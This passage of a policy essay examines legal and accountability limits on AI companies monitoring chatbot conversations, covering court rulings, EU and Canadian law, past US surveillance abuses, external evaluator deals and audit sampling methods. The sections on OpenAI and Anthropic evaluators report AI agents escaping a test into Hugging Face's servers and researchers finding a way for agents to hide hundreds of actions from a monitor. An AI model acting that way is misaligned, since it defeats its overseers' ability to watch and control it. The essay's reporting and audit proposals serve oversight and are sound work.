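The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extends this protection to much shorter periods. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a "geofence" warrant to make Google identify phones that had been nearby. The government argued that two hours of data revealed little and that Okello Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location service. The Court rejected both arguments, reasoning that a search does not become acceptable because it is brief and that people do not give up their privacy by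 using ordinary features of a phone.

*Chatrie* helps chatbot users because the Court compared location records with emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chatbot conversation about an illness or a marriage is at least as personal. The Court did not rule on chatbots, however. It said information is not truly shared when the user does not want a third party to see or use it, and someone who asks a chatbot a question does want the company's software to use it. But the same is true of someone who asks Google to search their email, so this difference should matter little.

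State courts may be less protective. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites *Commonwealth v Kurtz* (2025), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. A question to a chatbot closely resembles a search. *Chatrie* came later, though, and its reasoning about ordinary phone use makes *Kurtz* harder to defend.

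A provider's warning that it monitors conversations does not necessarily remove protection either. In *Maher*, the court held that Google's terms, which said it might review content, did not end the user's expectation of privacy against the government. Such terms can, however, count against a claim of privilege, the rule that keeps some conversations out of court altogether. In *United States v Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that lawyer–client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities. Investigators had seized the exchanges under a warrant, so the ruling does not settle whether they needed one.

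### Warrants and emergencies

In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. An undercover agent was talking online to a suspected administrator of child abuse sites, who shared some harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT. Investigators then asked OpenAI for details of the account used to send them. The demand was fairly narrow because it started with one suspect and prompts he had admitted writing. A warrant for data on everyone who had asked about a particular poison would also cover pharmacists, novelists and worried parents.

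Police can sometimes obtain a user's conversations without approaching the provider. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* describes a University of Missouri student who told ChatGPT that he had damaged 17 parked cars. Investigators found the conversation on his phone, which he had allowed them to search, so even strict limits on what OpenAI may disclose would not have helped him.

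The Stored Communications Act of 1986 gives the contents of messages some protection beyond the Constitution by generally forbidding the providers it covers to disclose them voluntarily. One exception lets a provider give the authorities communications relating to an emergency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider may decline to disclose them, and no judge has to approve its decision. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie* also left room for emergency searches without a warrant.

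This exception fits a user who says he has bought a rifle and is leaving for a school. It fits much less well when a scientist might finish a pathogen in a year, because the police would have time to go to a judge. The exception is also narrower than Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property as well as people. The policy could not authorise a disclosure that the Act forbids. But Congress wrote the Act for services that carry messages between people or store and process customers' data, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one of them.

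Emergency requests are also open to fraud. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers posing as police officers with urgent requests. Providers should therefore verify each request by calling the agency on a number they already have. The law could also require the police to explain each request to a judge within a few days of making it, which would discourage false claims of urgency without delaying a response to a real threat.

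### A search that can find only contraband

Supporters of automated monitoring could argue that a sufficiently precise scan is not a search. In *Illinois v Caballes* (2005), police led a drug-detection dog around a car stopped for speeding and found marijuana in the boot after the dog alerted there. The Supreme Court held that the sniff did not infringe any legitimate privacy interest, because it could reveal only the presence of drugs that nobody had a right to possess. The Court had said the same in *Jacobsen* about a chemical test for cocaine.

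The argument fits exact file matching fairly well. If an uploaded file has the same fingerprint as a known illegal image, the scan reveals the presence of that image and almost nothing about the user's other files. But the list of known images may include a legal picture by mistake, and software that tolerates small changes to an image can match the wrong one. Officials would also have to get into the account before scanning it. In *Florida v Jardines* (2013), the Court held that police conducted a search when they took a drug-detection dog onto a homeowner's porch.

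Judging intent from a conversation is very different, because the words are usually legal. A flag on a question about how a virus spreads reveals that a particular person asked it, even if they had a lawful reason. In the earlier example, 999 of every 1,000 flagged users were innocent, so the system would mostly reveal lawful conversations to investigators.

Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, objected that the dogs were unreliable. He cited a study in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5 and 60 per cent of the time in artificial tests. After a false alert, police may open an innocent driver's boot and see private belongings. The majority's argument therefore depends on a level of accuracy that many dogs lack and that would be much harder to achieve with a classifier meant to detect plotters.

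The government also cannot justify a broad scan by pointing to the plotter it caught. In *Chatrie*, the Court repeated an older principle that a search "is not to be made legal by what it turns up". *Caballes* is consistent with this, because a court can decide before a dog sniff begins that it could reveal only contraband, which nobody could promise about software that reads conversations.

### Limits in the European Union

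Under Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, member states may not impose a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor the information they carry or store, or to search for signs of illegal activity. Companies may still monitor voluntarily. The ban covers hosting services such as social networks, but how far a chatbot counts as one is unsettled.

Courts can still order a search for something specific. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a judge could order Facebook to remove posts identical to one that insulted an Austrian politician. The order could also cover posts with equivalent wording, provided that Facebook did not have to assess each one independently. An order to find everyone who might be planning an attack would require that kind of assessment.

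The Digital Services Act requires a hosting provider to promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty applies to what the provider already knows and does not require it to read everything. But the more a provider monitors voluntarily, the more it learns and may have to report.

The EU has separate rules on scanning private messages for child abuse material. In 2021 it created a temporary exemption from its rules on confidential communications so that providers could scan voluntarily, and it later extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. Scanning after that date needs a further exemption or another legal basis. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would have allowed orders requiring providers to scan. Parliament's 2023 position limited such orders to suspects and excluded end-to-end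 encrypted messages. In November 2025, member states agreed to drop compulsory scanning from their version and make the voluntary exemption permanent. These proposals mainly concern messages between people, so they would not settle how companies may monitor conversations with a chatbot.

### The passenger-data ruling

The Court of Justice came closest to ruling on automated monitoring to find terrorists in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking records to national authorities, which compare them with police databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists or serious criminals. As with chatbot monitoring, software checks everyone and people review the matches.

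The Court had figures showing that human review in 2018 and 2019 cleared at least five out of every six people whom the automated checks had identified. Precision was therefore at most about 17 per cent. This was roughly 170 times the precision of the first monitor in the worked example, partly because the checks also looked for serious crimes that are more common than mass-casualty plots.

The Court did not strike the system down, but it read strict conditions into the directive:

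- Officials may use it only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel.
- Someone must review every match individually before the authorities take action that harms the passenger.
- The criteria must be specific and proportionate, and may not discriminate.
- After six months, the authorities may keep a passenger's data only if there is objective evidence connecting that person with such crimes.

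The directive also requires officials to set the criteria beforehand. The Court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention and review. It worried that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had picked someone out, and that the person would then be unable to challenge the result properly in court.

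Anthropic's classifiers do not clearly fall under that ban, because staff retrain them and decide when to release each version. Their flags are still hard to explain, since nobody can read a classifier's learned weights as a list of reasons. A model that applies a written policy comes closer to having fixed criteria, but OpenAI warns that the reasons such a model gives may be invented. Reviewers should therefore record their own reasons for confirming a flag, not just endorse the model's.

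The ruling concerns states' use of passenger data and does not bind a company that monitors its own service. But if the EU required AI companies to search for terrorists, judges would probably impose similar limits. A conversation can reveal far more than a booking, so there is a good case for stricter ones.

### Canada's reporting bill

Canada is considering detailed rules on when AI companies should report users. The Logic reports that ministers began discussing regulation publicly after the Tumbler Ridge killings. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act, had its first reading on 10 June. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that by early December a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

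As introduced, the bill would have a new Digital Safety Commission publish guidelines on when companies "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but it contains no duty to report users to the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is low because reasonable suspicion in Canadian law requires only a possibility, and the bill applies that standard to a mere risk. OpenAI's old policy, by contrast, required credible and imminent planning.

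The bill also states that companies need not proactively search for harmful content. But if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure anyone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Software can do this only if it examines every message for such intentions. It could do so without storing the results, but the company would also have to assess how well the measure worked and report its findings to the Commission, so it would have a reason to keep records.

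The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* argues that voluntary action has not kept up with online harms. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* adds that American companies made the important safety decisions alone, with no Canadian regulator able to examine them. To keep more conversations from becoming dangerous, the Centre wants regulation of how companies design their chatbots, rather than simply a requirement that companies monitor private conversations and report them.

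Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks a law requiring AI firms to report online threats is possible, but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). Robert Diab, a law professor, told reporters that companies could help prevent violence by alerting the police, but that false alarms could overwhelm their reviewers. Matthew Trail, a legal scholar at Goethe University, objects to using chatbots to predict crime and questions whether companies should gather more personal data to improve those predictions, The AZB reports.

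The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF), a Canadian legal advocacy group, opposes the approach more broadly. Before the bill appeared, JCCF (2026) argued that reporting proposals could bring private AI use under state surveillance. JCCF's *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that vague duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue will make companies overcautious. A company with revenue of $20 billion could face a penalty of $600 million, while a needless police visit to a user would do it almost no harm. Such a company may feel compelled to follow even formally optional guidelines.

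The bill protects chatbot users less than social media users in two ways. It exempts private messages on social media from the companies' duties, but not conversations with chatbots, although people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend. It also states that a social network's measures against harmful content need not unreasonably limit users' expression, but does not state this for chatbots. The Commission would have to consider privacy and free expression when it writes guidelines, but Parliament could extend the statement about expression to chatbots in the bill itself.

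The rules on publication are more promising. Companies would have to publish any criteria they use for reporting users to the police, the number of reports they made, and the agencies that received them, though they could withhold confidential business information. The Commission would also learn the circumstances of each report, but the public version must omit them. Parliament could improve these rules by requiring companies to publish what happened to the people they reported, when the police tell them.

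Other laws require companies to intervene without naming users to the state. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report to a state office each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without identifying those users. This lets officials study how companies respond without giving the police a list of distressed people.

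### Warrants and general monitoring

To get an ordinary search warrant, the police must first show a judge enough evidence to establish probable cause, which means a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe what they may search. Courts do not define probable cause as a percentage, but a flag that is right one time in a thousand would surely not be enough. Even after a second review, when 8.6 per cent of the remaining flags are right, a flag might not be enough by itself.

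General monitoring examines everyone first and then selects suspects. Chatrie's lawyers compared the geofence warrant used against him to colonial general warrants, which let officials "search first and develop suspicions later", according to Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026). The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The geofence warrant falls between the two methods. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been near the credit union within half an hour of the robbery. Police narrowed the list to nine and then three before receiving names. If the robber was on the list throughout, the chance that any given person on it was guilty rose from about 5 per cent to 33 per cent. When a monitor starts searching ten million users for ten plotters, the chance that any given user is a plotter is one in a million.

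| | Warrant for a named suspect | Geofence warrant | Provider's monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason to search | Evidence about one person | A crime at a known place and time | A general risk of misuse |
| People whose data are examined | The suspect and their contacts | Everyone the records place nearby | Every user |
| Who approves it | A judge | A judge, though the police may choose whom to examine further | The company |
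| Main weakness | Misses plotters nobody suspects | Exposes innocent bystanders | Flags mostly innocent people |

In *Chatrie*, the judge who approved the warrant did not control every stage of the search. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that the warrant gave no criteria for narrowing the list of 19 users. The police first sought further data and account details for all 19, and asked for less only because Google insisted. Some of the data they received showed visits to homes, a school and a hospital. A judge who approves a search of many people should therefore also approve each step that reveals more about some of them.

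Advocates of monitoring argue that police cannot get a warrant to search a plotter whom nobody suspects. American law does allow some searches without individual suspicion, such as those at airports. In *City of Indianapolis v Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks meant to catch drug offenders, but said that the Constitution would almost certainly permit a suitably limited roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. A government could use this reasoning to defend a short search of AI accounts after a specific warning. It would be much harder to use it to defend permanent monitoring of everyone, because that would address a general and unending risk rather than an imminent attack.

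Expense also used to limit surveillance. In *Carpenter*, the Court observed that police had rarely followed anyone for long because it was difficult and expensive. EFF, an American digital-rights group, warns that AI sharply reduces the time and labour needed to process personal data. Police demands can also grow quickly once a method becomes easy. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

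A law could combine the two methods by letting the provider monitor its own service while requiring the state to get a warrant for anything beyond a short report. The warrant would name the account and the suspected crime, and the state could act without one in a real emergency. The law would also have to limit how officials use the material. Otherwise, a police officer who lawfully reads a conversation for signs of a biological weapon could generally use evidence of drug offences found there, and any flag for catastrophic misuse could lead to an investigation of ordinary crimes.

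Companies can also limit the state's access through design. In July 2025 Google moved location histories from its servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements for business customers could have a similar effect, because investigators would have to ask the customer who holds the keys for readable conversations. Investigators can still go to the provider for conversations from personal accounts.

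## Holding the operator to account

Legal limits on monitoring protect users only if somebody can find out when the operator breaks them, and then do something about it. Four questions decide whether that is possible:

1. Can outsiders learn the rules?
2. Can they check that the operator followed them?
3. Can someone whom the operator has wronged get redress?
4. Can anyone punish or remove the people responsible?

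Some of the fullest accounts of abuses in human-run surveillance come from the United States, where Congress, the courts and government inspectors have published a great deal about those by the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA).

### Who discovered the abuses

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a group of secret programmes to disrupt political organisations, from the Ku Klux Klan to the civil rights movement. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and tried to get people sacked. In 1964 the FBI posted Martin Luther King a tape from hidden microphones, with an unsigned note that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. The Church Committee, the Senate inquiry that also investigated the NSA's watch list, reported in 1976 that FBI headquarters had approved more than 2,300 COINTELPRO actions.

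Many FBI employees knew about COINTELPRO, but apparently none of them told the public while it was running. In March 1971 activists burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files to newspapers. One document included the programme's name, and the television reporter Carl Stern sued the government to find out what it meant.

NSA staff have also abused their access for private reasons. In September 2013 the agency's inspector general, George Ellard, told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused its interception systems. On his first day with access, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and an audit caught him four days later. Another listened to foreign women's calls for about five years before one of them told a government employee she suspected him of it. Several others confessed,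 some around the time of a lie-detector test. If so many cases emerged through confessions, the audits probably missed others.

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that software in the NSA's telephone records programme had been comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers. Officials had found the required reasonable suspicion for only 1,935 of them, or about 11 per cent. The agency had described the list wrongly to the court since 2006. It explained that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

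Good records can reveal improper searches, as the FBI's use of foreign-intelligence data shows. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their exchanges with Americans. FBI staff may search the results for an American only if they have reason to expect foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described more than 278,000 improper searches in an April 2022 opinion, which the government published 13 months later. One analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, but Justice Department auditors found that only eight of the names had sufficient ties to foreign activity. Other searches were for 133 people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder.

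| Abuse | Who exposed it | When the public learned | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COINTELPRO | Burglars, then reporters and a Senate committee | From 1971 | New rules for the FBI, and hardly any punishment |
| NSA staff spying on partners | Audits, confessions and a complaint from one of the women | 2013 | Some lost pay or rank, and others resigned first |
| NSA alert list | Justice Department lawyers | 2013 | For some months, the court had to approve searches individually |
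| Improper FBI searches | Justice Department auditors | 2023, for the cases above | New training, approvals and software settings |

The public learned about the alert list only after an insider, Edward Snowden, had leaked documents about the telephone records programme.

### What American oversight can do

Outsiders can now learn many of the rules. The government has published court opinions and search procedures since 2013, and a 2015 law requires it to review significant opinions for release. The opinions often appear late and with passages blacked out.

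Checking compliance depends heavily on the agencies' honesty. Reggie Walton, then the surveillance court's chief judge, said in 2013 that the court had to rely on what the government told it and lacked the capacity to investigate breaches itself. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search about an American within 180 days. But auditors can examine only the searches that the system records. In October 2025 the department's inspector general described an FBI filtering tool that had let staff pick out communications involving particular people without the system recording this as a search.

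The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which assessed the telephone records programme, is more independent but easy to disable. It needs three members for a quorum, and President Trump left it with one when he dismissed three in January 2025. A judge ruled two of the dismissals unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. Congress keeps some control by authorising Section 702 for only a few years at a time. The 2024 renewal ran to April 2026, which gave legislators a deadline for demanding evidence.

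People who suspect they were targets rarely get redress, because secrecy prevents them from proving it. In *Clapper v Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. The Socialist Workers Party won $264,000 in damages over the FBI's campaign against it, but only in 1986, after COINTELPRO had been exposed and the case had lasted 13 years.

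Punishment is even rarer. In 1980 a jury convicted two senior FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of authorising illegal break-ins at the homes of people connected with the Weather Underground, a militant group. President Reagan pardoned both the next year. Ellard's letter mentions no prosecutions. Human-run surveillance therefore does well on only some of the four questions, and reaching that point took decades of scandal.

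### What AI providers publish

AI providers are better at publishing general rules than the intelligence agencies were before their scandals. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) points to its public usage policy, documentation for each new model family, and certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification is evidence that Anthropic has procedures, but not that reviewers judged a particular flag correctly.

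Published documents can reveal hidden rules, as Anthropic's did with Fable 5's silent switch to a weaker model, but an operator that wanted to keep such a rule secret would have left it out of them.

The companies' transparency figures cover bans, appeals and government requests, but not how many conversations employees opened, how many of those users were innocent, or how often an employee had no good reason to look. The American government publishes a comparable number, which is how often the FBI searches Section 702 data for information about Americans. These searches fell from as many as 3.4 million in the year to November 2021 to about 204,000 in the following year. More than half of the earlier total came from one hacking investigation, so the fall exaggerates the improvement, but publishing the number at least lets the public ask why it changed.

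Anthropic keeps a tamper-proof log of reviewers' access to stored conversations, so it could count how often this happens. Publishing the annual total, with the reasons for access grouped into broad categories, would reveal nothing about any user.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The promise followed an incident in July, when the company's AI agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four research organisations.

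The agreements do not appear to cover monitoring of users. OpenAI's announcement limits the first assessments to alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and to safeguards during training and internal use, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the AI commentator thezvi. Assessors will examine "monitoring systems", but these systems watch OpenAI's own AI agents. An assessor could therefore find every fault in them without learning whether an employee had read a journalist's chats.

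Each assessor has a narrow task:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | Versions of the model, test results and monitoring records from that run | Public findings, subject to redaction |
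| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, documents and researchers for six weeks | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, on terms that remain vague | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI has a lot of control over what these organisations learn. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company often approves each member of an assessment team and chooses which employees the team may interview. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on Apollo's approved list.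 None of the four organisations can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The terms on publication are better than the interview rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. Anything Apollo learns from an employee needs either formal confirmation by OpenAI or independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly, thezvi reports.

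Earlier evaluators had less freedom. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. In a pilot that ended in August, METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

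That pilot still shows why outside testing is worthwhile. In three weeks, two researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. Nobody has published a comparable test of how OpenAI monitors its users.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's main arrangement gives evaluators more access. The company announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and independence rules out holding shares in the company they assess.

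Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can question these in public without revealing the redacted text. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report but needs permission to publish.

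SecureBio's review comes closest to addressing catastrophic misuse, but it covered a risk report, not how Anthropic treats its users. METR's remit includes Anthropic's practices, so it could in principle examine the company's rules for reading conversations. However, it cannot access customer data, so it cannot check whether reviewers judged flagged conversations fairly. METR's list of its work since October 2025 includes reviews of sabotage, automated research and the monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic, but no review of how users are monitored.

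Keeping customer data from evaluators is a reasonable default, because a check meant to protect privacy would otherwise show private conversations to more strangers, and auditors can lose data too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key, although it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. An auditor of user monitoring could do most of its work with invented accounts and access logs from which the operator has removed the text. For the rest, it would need a small sample of real flagged conversations, under a duty of professional secrecy.

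All these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents its programme as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September. An operator could still end an arrangement after an embarrassing report, unless a contract or law prevented it.

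### Redress and punishment for AI providers

A user who loses their account knows it and can appeal, but users usually do not know if a reviewer has read their conversation or if their account carries a suspicion score. This puts them in the same position as the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. People in the European Union can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which should in principle include such a score, though exceptions may apply.

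American users have less recourse. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 sent most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opted out, and limited damages to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year. A biologist who lost months of notes through a mistaken ban would have little reason to pursue a claim.

Regulators can punish a company more effectively than one user can. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting staff and contractors watch customers' private videos. One employee had watched thousands of recordings of women, many from bedrooms and bathrooms. A colleague noticed what Ring's systems had missed and reported him, but her supervisor at first dismissed the complaint. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. The case shows that ordinary consumer law can reach this kind of abuse, but also that exposing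 it can depend on a colleague who is willing to persist.

State governments can also take a large provider to court over its safety decisions. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. The suit concerns the company's AI agents, not its treatment of users' data.

In principle, OpenAI's managers also answer to its nonprofit parent. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that safety and security decisions are the one area where the nonprofit kept full control after OpenAI restructured, because state attorneys general insisted on it. The group wants the nonprofit to answer for the Hugging Face attack. The nonprofit's control would extend to a decision to read users' conversations more widely only if that counted as a safety decision.

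### Logs and witnesses

Automation makes some abuses much easier to detect, because a well-designed system records who ran each search and when. Uniform rules also help, because an auditor who tests the system's current version learns something about how it treats every user, while an interview with one FBI agent reveals much less about how other agents behave.

The FBI's experience with Section 702 also shows how much a software setting can matter. Its systems used to include Section 702 data in searches by default, so staff across the bureau sometimes searched it without meaning to. In 2021 the FBI changed the default so that staff had to choose to include the data, which helped to reduce these mistakes.

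A malicious change would spread just as quickly. Suppose an operator secretly told its classifier to treat criticism of a minister as a sign of extremism. The new rule could affect ten million users overnight. Officers in a human-run system would need instructions, and some of them might object or go to a newspaper. If each of n people who know a secret has an independent chance p of disclosing it, the chance that at least one will do so is:

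1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing the secret, at least one of 500 people would almost certainly do so, while the chance with five people is about 5 per cent. This calculation shouldn't be trusted too far, because hundreds of people kept COINTELPRO secret. Agencies select loyal staff, and colleagues influence each other. Still, a system that needs only a few engineers has fewer possible witnesses.

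Witnesses also need protection. Anthropic gives its employees an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its policy on catastrophic risk, and says they can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. That channel might not cover reports of a reviewer who reads conversations out of curiosity, so operators should extend such channels to abuses of monitoring.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell legitimate disclosure from a leak. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of breaking rules on sensitive information and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The researchers say they lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's interests. Korbak had been a contact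 for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and says talking to METR was part of his job.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher. The public evidence does not settle who is right. Either way, employees who saw this may hesitate to speak to an auditor, particularly if the company knows who is on the interview list. A written right to speak to the auditor privately would give them some protection.

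Complete logs also do not help if they are too long for people to read. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that it had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. An auditor of user monitoring would face the same problem, so they would need to sample the logs carefully and have people check the sample.

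On balance, automated monitoring can be easier to audit than human-run surveillance, but it is more dangerous if nobody audits it. Its complete records help only if someone outside the operator can see them, and no published arrangement currently gives an outsider that access for the monitoring of ordinary users.

### Evidence an auditor should demand

An auditor can calculate roughly how much of the access log to read. If m entries are improper and the auditor examines a random fraction f of the log, the chance of examining at least one improper entry is about:

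1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

Suppose reviewers opened 10,000 conversations in a year, 20 of them without good reason. An auditor who examined 300 of the 10,000 at random would have a 46 per cent chance of including at least one of those 20, and an auditor who examined 1,500 would have a 96 per cent chance. The auditor also has to recognise that the conversation was opened improperly, so each opening needs a stated reason that the auditor can check.

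The auditor can also measure recall by planting invented conversations. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted attempts at catastrophic misuse, its measured recall is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 78 to 97 per cent.

The operator must not be able to tell which accounts are planted. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and reduced pollution only during it. With legal permission, the auditor could open accounts through the ordinary sign-up page and leave a sealed list of those accounts with a third party. The list would let the auditor stop a planted case before anyone called the police.

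The auditor should demand:

1. **The rules in force.** These include the classifiers' instructions, the thresholds, the list of harms and any confidential guidance for reviewers. The auditor should confirm that the software handling live traffic matches the approved version.
2. **A record of every rule change.** Each entry should give the old and new wording, the date, the reason, the people who requested and approved it, and how the number of flags changed afterwards. Requests from governments belong in it too.
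3. **The full access log.** It should cover searches, filters, exports and AI-written summaries as well as opened conversations, so that staff cannot avoid it by using a different tool.
4. **Results from planted misuse.** The cases should include projects split across sessions and accounts. The auditor should measure whether the monitor raised a flag, how long a reviewer took to respond, and whether the reviewer made the right decision.
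5. **Results from planted innocent users.** These should include biologists, security researchers, novelists and speakers of less-tested languages. Other accounts should criticise the operator or the government, to test for hidden political rules. A rule aimed at one named person could still escape these tests, which is why the auditor also needs the rules themselves.
6. **Outcomes for real users.** The operator should supply appeals, a random sample of bans that nobody appealed, and what the police found after each referral, where they have told the operator.
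7. **Proof of deletion.** The auditor should look for its planted conversations in storage and backups after the deadline for deleting them.
8. **Private interviews.** The auditor should choose the employees, without the operator's approval or presence, and see the complaints that staff have made internally. CNA reports that METR has proposed private staff interviews for assessments of AI developers.
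9. **The terms of the audit.** The published findings should disclose who chose and paid the auditor, what it could not examine, and where the operator redacted the text. They should also describe the version tested, the methods, the resources available and the checks on the results, which OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* already recommends for outside evaluations of models.

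## Keeping central control from becoming permanent

An operator has to answer auditors, appeals and courts only while somebody else can still remove or overrule it. Once nobody can, its control starts to become entrenched. Entrenchment has been difficult so far partly because surveillance needed many people.

### Labour as a limit on surveillance

In 1989 East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 189,000 unofficial informants, in a country of 16.4 million people. That is one officer or informant for every 59 inhabitants. At the same ratio, watching the United States would take nearly six million people.

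The Stasi had to pay its officers and keep them loyal, and its informants could exaggerate, invent things or quietly stop reporting. These officers and informants could not save the government. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig, and the thousands of police, soldiers and militia sent to stop them held back. From December, citizens occupied Stasi offices, partly to stop staff from destroying the files. The regime needed its armed forces to act, and it fell partly because they did not. There were other reasons too, the most important being that the Soviet Union did not intervene.

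Suppose people had to read a billion chatbot messages a day, at 30 seconds each:

1,000,000,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 8.3 million hours

8.3 million hours ÷ 8 hours ≈ 1.04 million people

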